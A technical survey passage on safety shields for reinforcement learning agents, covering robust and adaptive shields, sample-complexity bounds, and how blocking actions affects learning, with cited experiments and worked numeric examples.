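In the experiments, the program took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The bomb gridworld has 225 states and five actions, so 20,000 samples per pair total 22.5 million. With too few samples, the program could not build a shield for one version of Pacman, because the worst-case risk at the start exceeded the limit. When it could build one, the agents met the safety requirement, and with more samples their rewards approached those of agents with a fully known model.

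However, the tests were lenient. In four of the six environments, the limit allowed violations in up to half of all runs, and each evaluation had only 15 episodes. An agent that violates the requirement in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation, so for the strictest limit, 1%, the proof is better evidence than the measurements. But the proof applies only to the process that produced the samples, which was a simulator in every case.

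### Recomputing the shield during training

Robust shielding takes its samples from a simulator that can start in any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no such simulator and must collect data by acting. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The program counts outcomes while the agent learns its task, and after every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the model and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows an action if its minimum risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05. If no action passes, the shield allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

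They compared robust, optimistic and most-likely estimates. A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities in each interval, and an optimistic shield assumes the best. The most-likely estimate is a single number that combines the observed counts with a prior assumption. In their experiments, this prior acts like adding nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. After 20 crossings without a fall, the estimated risk of "cross" is therefore 9/38, or 0.24, which is far more cautious than the plain frequency of zero.

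The choice matters most in the first 1,000 episodes, when the shield has no data to draw on. In the example, when the agent is on the Path, a robust shield would allow only the detour, because the graph shows that it always leads to the Goal. It would block "approach", because the risk of a fall on the Ledge could be anything up to nearly 1. This block would tend to be permanent, like a critic's mistaken rejection, because the agent would never try "retreat". An optimistic shield would allow "approach" and both actions on the Ledge until the agent had fallen enough times.

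Brorholt and colleagues avoid the permanent block by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. On 5% of its steps, the agent picks at random from all available actions. In the example, this leads to about 25 approaches in the first 1,000 episodes, and some may end in a fall. When they applied the shield to random exploration too, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

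During the first 1,000 episodes, the robust and most-likely shields mostly used the fallback rule, because no action met the threshold. After one or two updates, at least one action met it at most steps in four of the five environments. The estimates improved more slowly in the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. Intervals with a PAC guarantee also took longer to become precise enough, and sometimes never did.

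One reason is that these intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same width for rare and common outcomes. With the same 95% confidence as before, a shield that accepts "retreat" once the upper end of the interval falls below 0.02 needs about 25,000 retreats if it uses a Hoeffding interval, but about 1,200, including a dozen falls, if it uses a Clopper–Pearson interval. The default method of Brorholt and colleagues uses narrower intervals that start from a prior range and shrink with the data. These converge to the true probabilities but carry no guarantee for a finite number of observations.

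The experiments ran each configuration 100 times, and a model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a complete model, calculated the final policies' risks exactly, so the safety figures are more reliable than estimates from a few test episodes. In the "gravity" environment, the agent earns rewards close to a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy ended in a violation 99.2% of the time, with a reward of 30.35. A shield with the true probabilities lowered this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The default adaptive shield reached about 4%, but the reward dropped to 8.27. Uncertainty about the model can therefore greatly reduce the reward even when the final policy is about as safe.

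Being cautious about the probabilities did not always make policies safer. In the aircraft task, the default robust shield ended with a violation rate of 8.3%. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the probability intervals for that route were narrower than those for other routes. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield lets the agent try other routes until the data suggest they are unsafe.

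The frequency of updates also had large effects, but no frequency was best in every environment. In "antlion", where the agent must get around a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to a reward of −10.74 and a violation rate of 9.7%, compared with 6.17 and 3.7% when updating every 1,500 episodes. In the gravity environment, less frequent updates raised both the reward and the risk.

Choosing a short horizon to limit the accumulation of model errors can be dangerous, as the next table shows. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a risk at every step, and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

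| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: violations | Gravity: violations | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent still took the dangerous road. Longer horizons reduced violations in the gravity environment too, but the agent then earned almost no reward. Model error probably explains part of this loss, since a robust shield has to allow for the worst case at every additional step.

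### Learning the model's states from traces

Sometimes the designer doesn't know the graph either. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) build the whole model from traces, which are recorded sequences of actions and observations. Their algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree, where traces that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges nodes when a statistical test finds no significant difference in what followed them. The merged nodes become the model's states, and the counts on the branches give its transition probabilities.

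The first shield allows everything. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new model from all traces collected so far and computes a new shield from it. If the model has no data for an action, the program assumes during training that the action leaves the agent in the same state. An untried "cross" therefore counts as harmless, so the agent can explore, but the shield can't prevent the first fall. For use after training, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating every unknown action as a violation instead. They acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations for the program to learn what is dangerous.

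They tested the method on 24 gridworlds with pits and slippery tiles, in three layouts of eight sizes each. Training lasted 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, and they repeated every experiment 30 times. The results were mixed:

- In the three smallest versions of the "zigzag" and "wall" layouts, learned shields made hardly any difference.
- In the fourth zigzag version, agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and agents without one needed about twice as long. Until then, the agents with a shield fell into pits in nearly every evaluation run.
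- In the largest wall version, all 30 agents with a shield learned to reach the goal reliably within about 18,000 episodes. Agents without a shield still failed to do so consistently after 30,000.
- In the layout with slippery shortcuts, the shield had almost no effect at any size, perhaps because the pits lay further from the best routes.

Shields helped most in the wall layout where the learned model had far fewer states than the environment. The model could be this small because the observations contained only the type of terrain and whether there was a pit on each neighbouring tile, which let the program apply what it learned at one pit to all similar ones. These observations also build in considerable prior knowledge, since someone had to decide which features matter for safety and provide a sensor for adjacent pits. The shield looked only two steps ahead, so model errors had little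 time to accumulate. The method gives no guarantee for a finite number of traces.

### Shields under partial observability

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations don't always determine the state. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, a shield can still guarantee safety if the underlying transition structure is known. A shield that works without probabilities keeps a list of all states that fit the observations and actions so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them. To update the list, it needs the transition graph and the set of observations each state can produce. If the designer wrongly assumes that a sensor never fails, the true state may drop off the list.

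A probabilistic shield needs the sensor's error rate as well. Suppose one ledge in ten is crumbling, and that "retreat" carries a risk of 0.5 on a crumbling ledge and 0.01 on a firm one. The sensor recognises every firm ledge but reports one crumbling ledge in ten as firm. When it reports a firm ledge, the probability that the ledge is crumbling is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.011$$

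The risk of "retreat" is then about 0.015. A shield that treats the sensor's reading as correct uses 0.01, which is a third too low, and a shield that must be safe on every possible ledge can't accept the action. Calculating the 0.015 figure requires two more numbers, the share of crumbling ledges and the sensor's error rate, and someone has to measure both.

Designers sometimes create partial observability on purpose by giving the shield a simplified view of the state. Robust shielding allows this, but its optimality theorem then requires that the full history can be recovered from the history of simplified states and actions. Otherwise, the shield may have to block a policy that is safe because of details the shield can't see. A simplified view can also fail to produce a smaller model. In the small wall gridworlds of Tappler and colleagues, tiles that looked alike led to different outcomes,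 so the learning algorithm had to add states to distinguish them, and the resulting models were slightly larger than the gridworlds themselves.

For camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict how an environment will develop. The network condenses the images seen so far into an internal state. Starting from that state, the program repeatedly simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and estimates the risk as the share of simulations that contain a violation. On Seaquest, this version had a low rate of violations and obtained more reward than the other methods tested, averaged over five training runs. Its safety guarantee depends on the network's predictions being accurate enough, and the method does not verify this, so in this respect it is closer to a safety critic than to a classical shield.

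### How many visits a guarantee requires

In its model-based mode, RECREG estimates the transition probabilities from counts and checks proposed actions on the estimated model. It divides the allowed risk among the steps in the same way as with a known model. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the check is reliable if the agent has visited every state-action pair at least

$$n = c\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |\mathcal S|\, \ln\frac{|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal S|}{\delta}$$

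times, where $c$ is a constant that the theorem leaves open and $\delta$ limits the probability that the estimates are too inaccurate. With a horizon of 20, a tolerance of 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, the calculation is

$$n = 2000^2 \times 100 \times \ln 8000 \approx 3.6 \text{ billion}$$

The 400 pairs together need 1.4 trillion steps, which would take about 17 days at a million simulated steps per second. Dangerous pairs need as many visits as harmless ones. An action like "cross", with a 5% risk of falling, would cause about 180 million falls before the guarantee applied. The shield can't prevent these falls, because it becomes reliable only after the required visits, and blocking the action would prevent the remaining ones.

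The theorem allows a failure probability of $2\delta$ at every step, and these probabilities add up over the run. With $\delta = 0.05$, the sum reaches 1 after ten steps, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. For 95% confidence over 20 steps, $\delta$ has to be 0.00125, which raises the count to 5.1 billion. The horizon $H$ has a much stronger effect because it is squared in the formula. The theorem assumes that any action whose long-run risk is too high already exceeds the threshold within $H$ steps. An environment like crossroads, where the shield needed to look 100 steps ahead, would take 25 times as many visits as one with a horizon of 20.

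These numbers of visits are sufficient in the worst case, but a particular environment may need far fewer, and few tasks require an accuracy of 0.0005 in every state. The factor of 100 for the states is needed because any action might lead to any state. If the designer knows that each action has only two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy after about 19 million visits. If one of those outcomes has a probability of about 0.01, a Clopper–Pearson interval becomes narrow enough after roughly 600,000 visits.

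The robust shields worked with at most 20,000 samples per pair, 180,000 times fewer than the formula requires. They still had a guarantee because they calculated their intervals from the observed outcomes, while the formula has to hold for every environment before any data is seen. Most of their safety limits were also much looser than a tolerance of 0.01. The adaptive shields became useful after one or two thousand episodes in most environments, but their default estimates had no finite-data guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG met its safety targets in almost all of their small test environments and fell short mainly in those with more states.

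Learning the model therefore requires the data and failures that a shield was supposed to avoid. Prior knowledge can reduce both considerably. If the graph is known, the learner doesn't have to search for unlikely outcomes. A good choice of safety-relevant features reduces the number of states. In the Pacman task, the coins can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways, but they don't affect safety, so the shield needs only 4,624 states for the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

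Knowing that many states share the same physics also helps. In the bomb gridworld, the agent slips with probability 0.1 on almost every tile. A designer who knows that this probability is the same on all these tiles, but not its value, can estimate it from all steps together. Then 20,000 steps on harmless tiles give as accurate an estimate as 20,000 samples for each of the 1,125 state-action pairs would if each pair were estimated separately, and the agent doesn't have to go near a bomb to collect them.

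## What blocking actions does to the agent's learning

Blocking an action also changes the experience the agent uses to learn its task. When a filter (a shield or a safety critic that checks actions) blocks an action, the agent doesn't find out what that action would have led to. What it learns instead depends on where the filter acts and what the program records.

### Filtering before or after the choice

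A filter can act before the choice by giving the agent a list of allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this pre-shielding. As *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes, the program sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the others:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, m(s,a')}$$

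Here $m(s,a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one. On the Ledge, for example, the policy might cross with probability 0.7 and retreat with probability 0.3. If the filter blocks "cross", the agent retreats with probability 1. If no action is allowed, a default policy takes over. The agent always executes the action it chose, so the record in the replay buffer is unambiguous.

In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the filter substitutes another if it rejects the proposal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, which uses a random safe action or a backup controller, from projection, which uses the safe action closest to the proposal. A developer can attach such a filter to almost any learning algorithm, whereas pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. But with post-shielding,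 each step has both a proposed action and an executed one, and the developer has to decide which to store.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the filter blocks "approach" on the Path and executes "detour" instead, and the agent reaches the Goal for a reward of 6. If the program stores the proposed action, it records "approach" as the action that led to the Goal and the reward. The agent then has no reason to prefer "detour". The record is accurate as long as the same filter runs, because proposing "approach" does lead to a reward of 6, but it becomes false once the filter lets "approach" through.

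When a filter replaces an agent's proposed action, crediting the result to the proposal can mislead a neural network. For example, if the agent proposes accelerating near a wall and the filter brakes instead, training may credit accelerating with the result of braking. The network may then also raise its estimate for accelerating in similar states where the filter doesn't intervene.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the executed action. The agent then records that "detour" led to the Goal, which is true under any filter. However, nothing lowers its estimate for "approach". If that estimate starts at 10, the agent proposes "approach" on every visit and the filter replaces it. This does no harm if the replacement is the best allowed action. But if a third route gave a reward of 8, the agent would seldom take it, even after discovering it, because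 its estimate for "approach" would still be higher.

Storing the executed action also requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes storing the executed action as treating the filter like an expert. On-policy algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions they have sampled, so they normally store the proposed action.

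Another option is to keep the proposed action in the training data but subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the filter intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues tested the different filters with five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All the filtered agents stayed safe, replacement performed best on average, and the penalty improved performance further. Both are stabilization tasks, so the safe actions are mostly also the ones that perform well. The ranking may not hold for tasks where safety and performance conflict.

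### When many proposals become one action

Projection creates a further problem when actions are continuous. Suppose a motor command $u$ is safe up to 0.3 and the reward is $-(u-0.1)^2$, so the best command is 0.1. The filter changes proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, so both earn −0.04. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by calculating which small change to the proposal would increase the reward. At 0.9, no small change affects the reward, so the agent never learns to propose 0.1.

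When an agent outputs several commands, the filter may remove only part of the learning signal. If the filter limits only acceleration, the agent can still learn to correct its steering from that step. If it limits both, the agent may learn nothing.

Some programs treat the filter as part of the environment and train a value network, which estimates future reward, on the proposed actions. A perfectly accurate network would give 0.5 and 0.9 the same value, so its slope there would be zero. Other programs treat the filter as part of the policy and differentiate through the projection. With $G$ for expected future reward, $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\tilde u$ for the executed command, the chain rule gives

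$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial \tilde u}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde u}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

In the example, the first factor is −0.4, which correctly indicates that a smaller command would be better. But the second factor is 0 because a small change to the proposal doesn't change the executed command, so the product is 0.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms that pick actions at random and learn only the values of states, the updates are also identical. With deterministic policies, the updates differ. If the filter is part of the policy, differentiating through the projection always produces the zero factor. If it is part of the environment, a value network has to learn that the region is flat,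 and an imperfect network usually keeps some slope, which can lead the policy back to safe actions. Aliasing therefore does more harm when the filter is part of the policy.

Their experiments with TD3, a deterministic-policy algorithm, are consistent with this. The two arrangements performed about equally on a pendulum. On a quadrotor, a navigation task and building heating control, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

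The usual correction is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, $w\,\|u-\tilde u\|^2$. With $w=1$ and an executed action of 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 for proposing 0.9 and 0.04 for proposing 0.5, so the agent has a reason to propose actions closer to the safe range. If the filter is part of the environment, the program subtracts this penalty from the reward. If the filter is part of the policy, the program can add the distance directly to the policy's training loss, but this moves proposals only to the edge of the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second network to predict all future penalties, which can also move proposals into the interior.

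Both corrections for a filter inside the policy improved TD3 in all four tasks. The second network worked better in three, and the direct loss worked better in navigation, where the shortest routes pass close to obstacles and the best safe actions lie at the edge of the safe set. The corrected versions matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment, but they needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each method. A developer who can't try several weights should expect worse results, since large weights considerably worsened the penalised version on the pendulum.

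Aliasing does little harm when the best safe action is at the edge of the safe range. If the ideal command were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the filter would replace every proposal above 0.3 with 0.3, the best safe command. A penalty would then discourage harmless proposals. This may be why the corrections slightly reduced performance in navigation with A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions from a probability distribution.

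### Fixed filters and changing filters

Several reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge, provided that the environment's probabilities and rewards stay the same. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, show that a fixed filter preserves these proofs. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The agent then learns in an environment with

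$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\varphi(s,a)), \qquad r_\varphi(s,a) = r(s,\varphi(s,a))$$

where $r$ is the reward. If $\varphi$ never changes, neither do $P_\varphi$ and $r_\varphi$. The filtered environment is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, and the existing proofs apply to it.

Oh and colleagues also prove that filtering need not lower reward in the long run. Their filter allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe with certainty, and replaces any other action with one of these. It leaves safe policies unchanged and makes all others safe, so the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires that runs start in states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty, and that the same filter stays on after training. In simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, filtered agents had no safety violations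 during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

The proof requires zero risk, so such a filter would never let the agent approach the Ledge, where even retreating can cause a fall. If a filter blocks more than it has to, the agent still converges, but only to the best policy the filter allows, which may earn much less reward.

A filter counts as fixed only if it always gives the same response to the same proposed action in the same state. A shield that allows two approaches in a run and blocks the third is not fixed, unless the state includes the remaining budget, as it does in ProbShield.

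If the critic keeps learning or the program recomputes the shield, $\varphi$ changes during training. Proposing "approach" may lead to the Goal by way of the detour before an update and to the Ledge after it. To the agent, the environment has changed, although the physical world is the same. Old records of proposed actions then describe the old filter. Records of executed actions remain correct, but the value of the next state still depends on what the filter will allow there, so the agent's estimates can settle only after the filter stops changing.

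### Zero value for rejected actions

The task policy in RECREG has to learn while the backup policy, and with it the filter, is still changing. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore modify the Bellman update for expected reward:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} G(s',a')\big] & \text{if the filter allows } a \text{ in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After a rejection, the program moves the estimate for the proposed action toward zero, then updates the estimate for the backup action that the agent executed. In the example, "approach" ends at 0 and "detour" at 6, so the agent learns to propose the detour itself.

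The accompanying proposition requires a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards that are never negative. Zero is then the lowest possible value, so a rejected action can't be valued above an allowed one. With negative rewards the update would still converge, but possibly to the wrong values. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the detour takes five steps, "detour" is worth about −5 and the rejected "approach" is worth 0, so the agent keeps proposing "approach". RECREG's average return in the MediaStreaming test was about −21, so some rewards there must have been negative. Unless the program shifted them during training, the proposition doesn't cover that test. Adding a constant to every reward would satisfy the condition, but where runs vary in length it would also reward the agent for prolonging them.

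Recovery RL instead stores the proposed action as if the agent had executed it. Goodall and Belardinelli object that an inaccurate filter may let a dangerous but rewarding action through early in training, after which the task policy can get stuck proposing it. Suppose a few early crossings raised the estimate for "approach" to 10. Once the filter blocks "approach", its new records have a reward of 6, and the estimate falls toward 6, slowly if the buffer still holds many old records. The estimate ends up equal to the one for "detour", so the agent may keep proposing both. If the filter is fixed, this doesn't harm the executed behaviour, and the convergence argument of Oh and colleagues applies to Recovery RL's records too. The objection matters more while the filter is changing, or if someone later removes it.

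RECREG met its safety targets more reliably than Recovery RL in the small test environments. But the two methods also measure risk differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update.

Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the task policy's estimates converge with probability 1 even while the backup policy is learning, because the filter settles as the backup policy approaches the safest one. The proof relies on standard conditions for the size of the updates. In practice, these require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a filter makes less likely. Thresholds that shrink from step to step cause another problem. The filter may allow "approach" on the first step and reject it on the third, so a single entry $G(s,a)$ can't be right for both unless the state includes the step number.

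### Faster and slower learning

Filtering often speeds up learning because the agent spends less time in regions it has to avoid, and fewer of its episodes end early. In a gridworld with lava and slippery tiles, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared pre-shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against no shield, averaging over five runs each. The shielded agents reached high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

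Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared shields that were active during learning with shields added only at deployment. Agents that had learned with the shield performed better, because a shield added later interferes with a policy that never had to take it into account. (They call the deployment-only version "post-shielding", a different use of the term from the one above.)

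Filtering slows learning when it blocks too much of the agent's exploration. In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023), the robot's filter multiplies the probability of a blocked action by a factor. Learning diverged when this factor was zero during training, probably because the agent explored too little. A factor of about 0.5 worked better in simulations with noisy sensors, but the robot can still take blocked actions. In the drone demonstrations of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, agents also learned faster under shields that allowed a little risk than under one that allowed none.

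A filter can also push the agent toward hazards that the filter doesn't check for. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a car trained with a filter against collisions with obstacles hit the curb more often than a car trained without the filter, perhaps because swerving around obstacles took it closer to the edge of the road.

### Removing the filter after training

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a blocked action has little opportunity to learn that the action is dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a two-player version of Snake, with a shield that computes the risk of collisions during play. They also tried "informed" shields, which give the agent a reward of −100 for every action they block. All the shielded agents received more reward during training than the unshielded one.

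The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training, in a version of the game that rewards risky attacks on the other snake. The shield used with the trained agents always had a threshold of 0.01.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
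| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agents trained with one won fewer games and caused more collisions than the agent trained without one. When tested with the shield, no agent lost through a collision, and the differences in wins were small enough to be due to chance. In this game, shielding avoided collisions during training but, unlike in the tests of hybrid systems, gave no clear advantage in the final result.

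The penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties made the safety objective harder to learn because they punish actions that might lead to a collision later, rather than the action that directly causes one. Another likely reason is that the shielded agents had seldom been in serious danger and so had little practice escaping it.

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. The deployed system therefore needs the sensors and computing power to run it, and if the shield fails, the agent's policy may be more dangerous than one learned through ordinary training. Developers can measure this dependence by switching the shield off in a simulator. They should also use a simulator to test the effect of loosening the threshold after training, because a looser threshold allows actions whose consequences the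 agent has never seen.

If the shield can't stay on, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying it during training with a probability that falls over time. The agent then begins to receive the negative rewards that the shield had prevented. These rewards come from real violations, so the method suits simulators and tasks where a violation is unfortunate but not dangerous.

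## Putting a learned critic inside a shield

Several methods combine a shield with neural networks, and their guarantees depend on what the networks do. A bad network that only proposes actions lowers reward, but one that also estimates risk can cause safety violations, even when the calculations built on its estimates are correct.

### A neural task policy under a proved shield

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, keep everything that safety depends on in symbolic form. Their algorithm, REVEL, works with continuous states and actions. The task policy $f$ is a neural network. The shield $g$ is a backup policy that divides the state space into regions and uses a linear formula in each. An inductive invariant $\phi$ accompanies the shield. This is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe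 state, and that the agent can't leave while $g$ chooses the actions. At each step the agent executes

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P^{\#}(s,a)$ is the set of all states that action $a$ could lead to in the worst case. The developer has to supply $P^{\#}$ as a formula.

The double integrator, the particle that has to stay between −1 and 1, shows how this check works. Suppose the shield brakes fully whenever it intervenes, and $\phi$ contains the states from which braking stops the particle in time. The particle is at 0.5, moving right at a speed of 0.9, and the agent picks a new action every 0.1 seconds. If the network proposes full acceleration, the particle would reach 0.595 with a speed of 1.0, and braking from there would stop it at 1.095. The state after accelerating is therefore outside $\phi$,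 so the shield brakes instead. If the network proposes to coast, the particle could still stop at 0.995, so the shield allows it. But if a gust could add 0.02 to the speed, the stopping point could be 1.013, and the shield would reject coasting too.

The check uses only the proposed action, so the program never has to prove anything about the network. Anderson and colleagues designed it this way because repeatedly verifying neural networks during learning is computationally infeasible.

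A fixed shield like this can restrict the agent more than necessary, so REVEL also improves the shield. In each round, it first trains the network to imitate the current shield. It then trains the network to increase reward, leaving $g$ and $\phi$ unchanged. Finally, it fits a new shield to the behaviour of the combined policy, splitting regions where a finer division helps, and computes a new invariant.

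In this last step, the new shield may imitate the policy poorly or copy mistakes from the policy's unverified network. This can hurt the shield's performance but not its safety, because the program only considers linear formulas whose coefficients lie in ranges it has already proved safe. The proof uses abstract interpretation, a technique that calculates with whole sets of states at once. These sets include every state the agent can reach, and may include some it can't. The network's imitation of the shield is also inexact, but the agent stays safe because it still checks every action the network proposes.

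The objection is more convincing about reward. Each round starts with a network that imitates the shield, so the network has to relearn anything that a piecewise linear policy can't express. Anderson and colleagues derive a bound on regret, which here means the average shortfall compared with the best policy of the shield's type. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} \;+\; \beta \;+\; L\,\zeta$$

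Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\epsilon$ the imitation error, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ the noise and bias in the training signal. $\zeta$ is an upper limit on how often the shield intervenes, and $L$ measures how sharply the training signal can change between similar policies. More rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term, so a gap remains if the imitation error persists. The derivation assumes that the objective is convex, which is generally not true in reinforcement learning.

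REVEL's safety depends on $P^{\#}$ covering everything that can really happen. The developer must also write the first shield by hand and prove it safe. Because REVEL plans for the worst case, it would keep the agent off the Ledge altogether. Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on 10 control problems and report that it explored safely in many cases where constrained policy optimization did not, and that it found better policies than a version with a fixed shield.

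Another method, verification-guided shielding, starts with a trained network. A verifier divides the state space into regions and tries to prove that the network chooses only safe actions in each. The agent then uses the shield only in regions where the proof failed. This saves computing time during operation, but it doesn't remove the need for a model or make training safer. Any further training invalidates the proofs.

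Skipping checks can save a lot of time if the shield is slow. For RECREG on the MiniPacman task, Goodall and Belardinelli measured about 2,600 steps per second without a model check at each step, and about 27 with a check based on 10,000 simulated runs. An agent that could skip such a check on 90% of its steps would reach about 250 steps per second.

### A learned critic with a cost budget

ProSh replaces the shield's model with a critic. Like ProbShield, it adds the remaining budget to the state, but the budget is an expected discounted cost. The critic $\hat Q(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after an action. The agent gives each action a budget $y$, which must be at least the critic's estimate. After the action, the new budget is

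$$x' = y - \hat Q(s,a) + \hat V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s') = \gamma_c \min_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The agent thus keeps any surplus above the estimated minimum, whichever state it reaches.

If the proposed actions would exceed the available budget, the shield sometimes replaces them with the action the critic rates safest. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the discount is negligible, and the agent is on the Ledge with a budget of 0.02. The policy proposes "cross", with an estimated cost of 0.05, and the safest action is "retreat", with an estimated cost of 0.01. The shield then crosses with probability 0.25 and retreats with probability 0.75, for an average cost of exactly 0.02. After retreating, the agent has no surplus left, so it has to take the detour.

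The safety theorem in *ProSh* states that if the starting budget $x_0$ covers the estimated minimum cost, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. (The version proved in the appendix has $x_0/\gamma_c$ instead of $x_0$, which makes little difference for discount factors near 1.) In the proof, each step adds up to $2\Delta$ to the possible excess, and the discounted sum of these additions gives the second term.

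The experiments used $\gamma_c = 0.995$, so the second term is $400\Delta$. With a cost limit of 10, an error of 0.025 in a single state is enough to double the bound. Each step costs at most 1, so no run can have a discounted cost above 200. The bound exceeds this maximum, and is therefore uninformative, once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.475. An untrained critic could easily have an error that large. The bound is also pessimistic because it counts errors in states that the agent never visits.

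This safety bound also holds in random environments. Only the guarantee that the best shielded policy earns nearly as much reward as the best policy within the risk limit requires a deterministic environment. In the example of two rooms reached by a coin toss, suppose the risk limit is 0.5, and the fatal action earns 10 in room 1 and nothing in room 2. The best policy takes the fatal action only in room 1 and earns 5 on average. ProSh gives the agent the same surplus of 0.5 in both rooms, so in room 1 it can take the fatal action only half the time, and it earns 2.5 on average. ProbShield would let the agent reserve the whole budget for room 1. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one outcome, so the budget doesn't need to be divided. *ProSh* suggests in its conclusion that the division of the budget among outcomes could be learned.

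Exploration weakens the guarantee further. If a random policy replaces the shielded one on a share $\xi$ of the steps, a second theorem adds

$$\frac{\xi}{(1-\gamma_c)\,\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c\big)}$$

to the bound for costs of at most 1 per step. With $\xi = 0.01$ this is about 134, far above a limit of 10. The experiments also added random noise to every action, while the theorem is useful only when random actions are rare.

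Anyone implementing ProSh from its formulas may want to check the signs. The theory raises an action's budget to at least the critic's estimate, but the implementation formula takes the smaller of the budget and the estimate. The training loss for the backup policy also favours high estimated costs. Both formulas would be correct if the program stored costs as negative numbers, so these are probably slips in the notation.

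### A learned world model with a critic at its horizon

Approximate model-based shielding simulates futures with a neural network called a world model, as the camera-image version of RECREG does. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses DreamerV2, an earlier version of the DreamerV3 algorithm described above. It adds a network, trained on expert labels for unsafe states, that predicts the cost of each simulated state. If too many simulated futures violate the safety requirement, a backup policy trained to minimise cost takes over.

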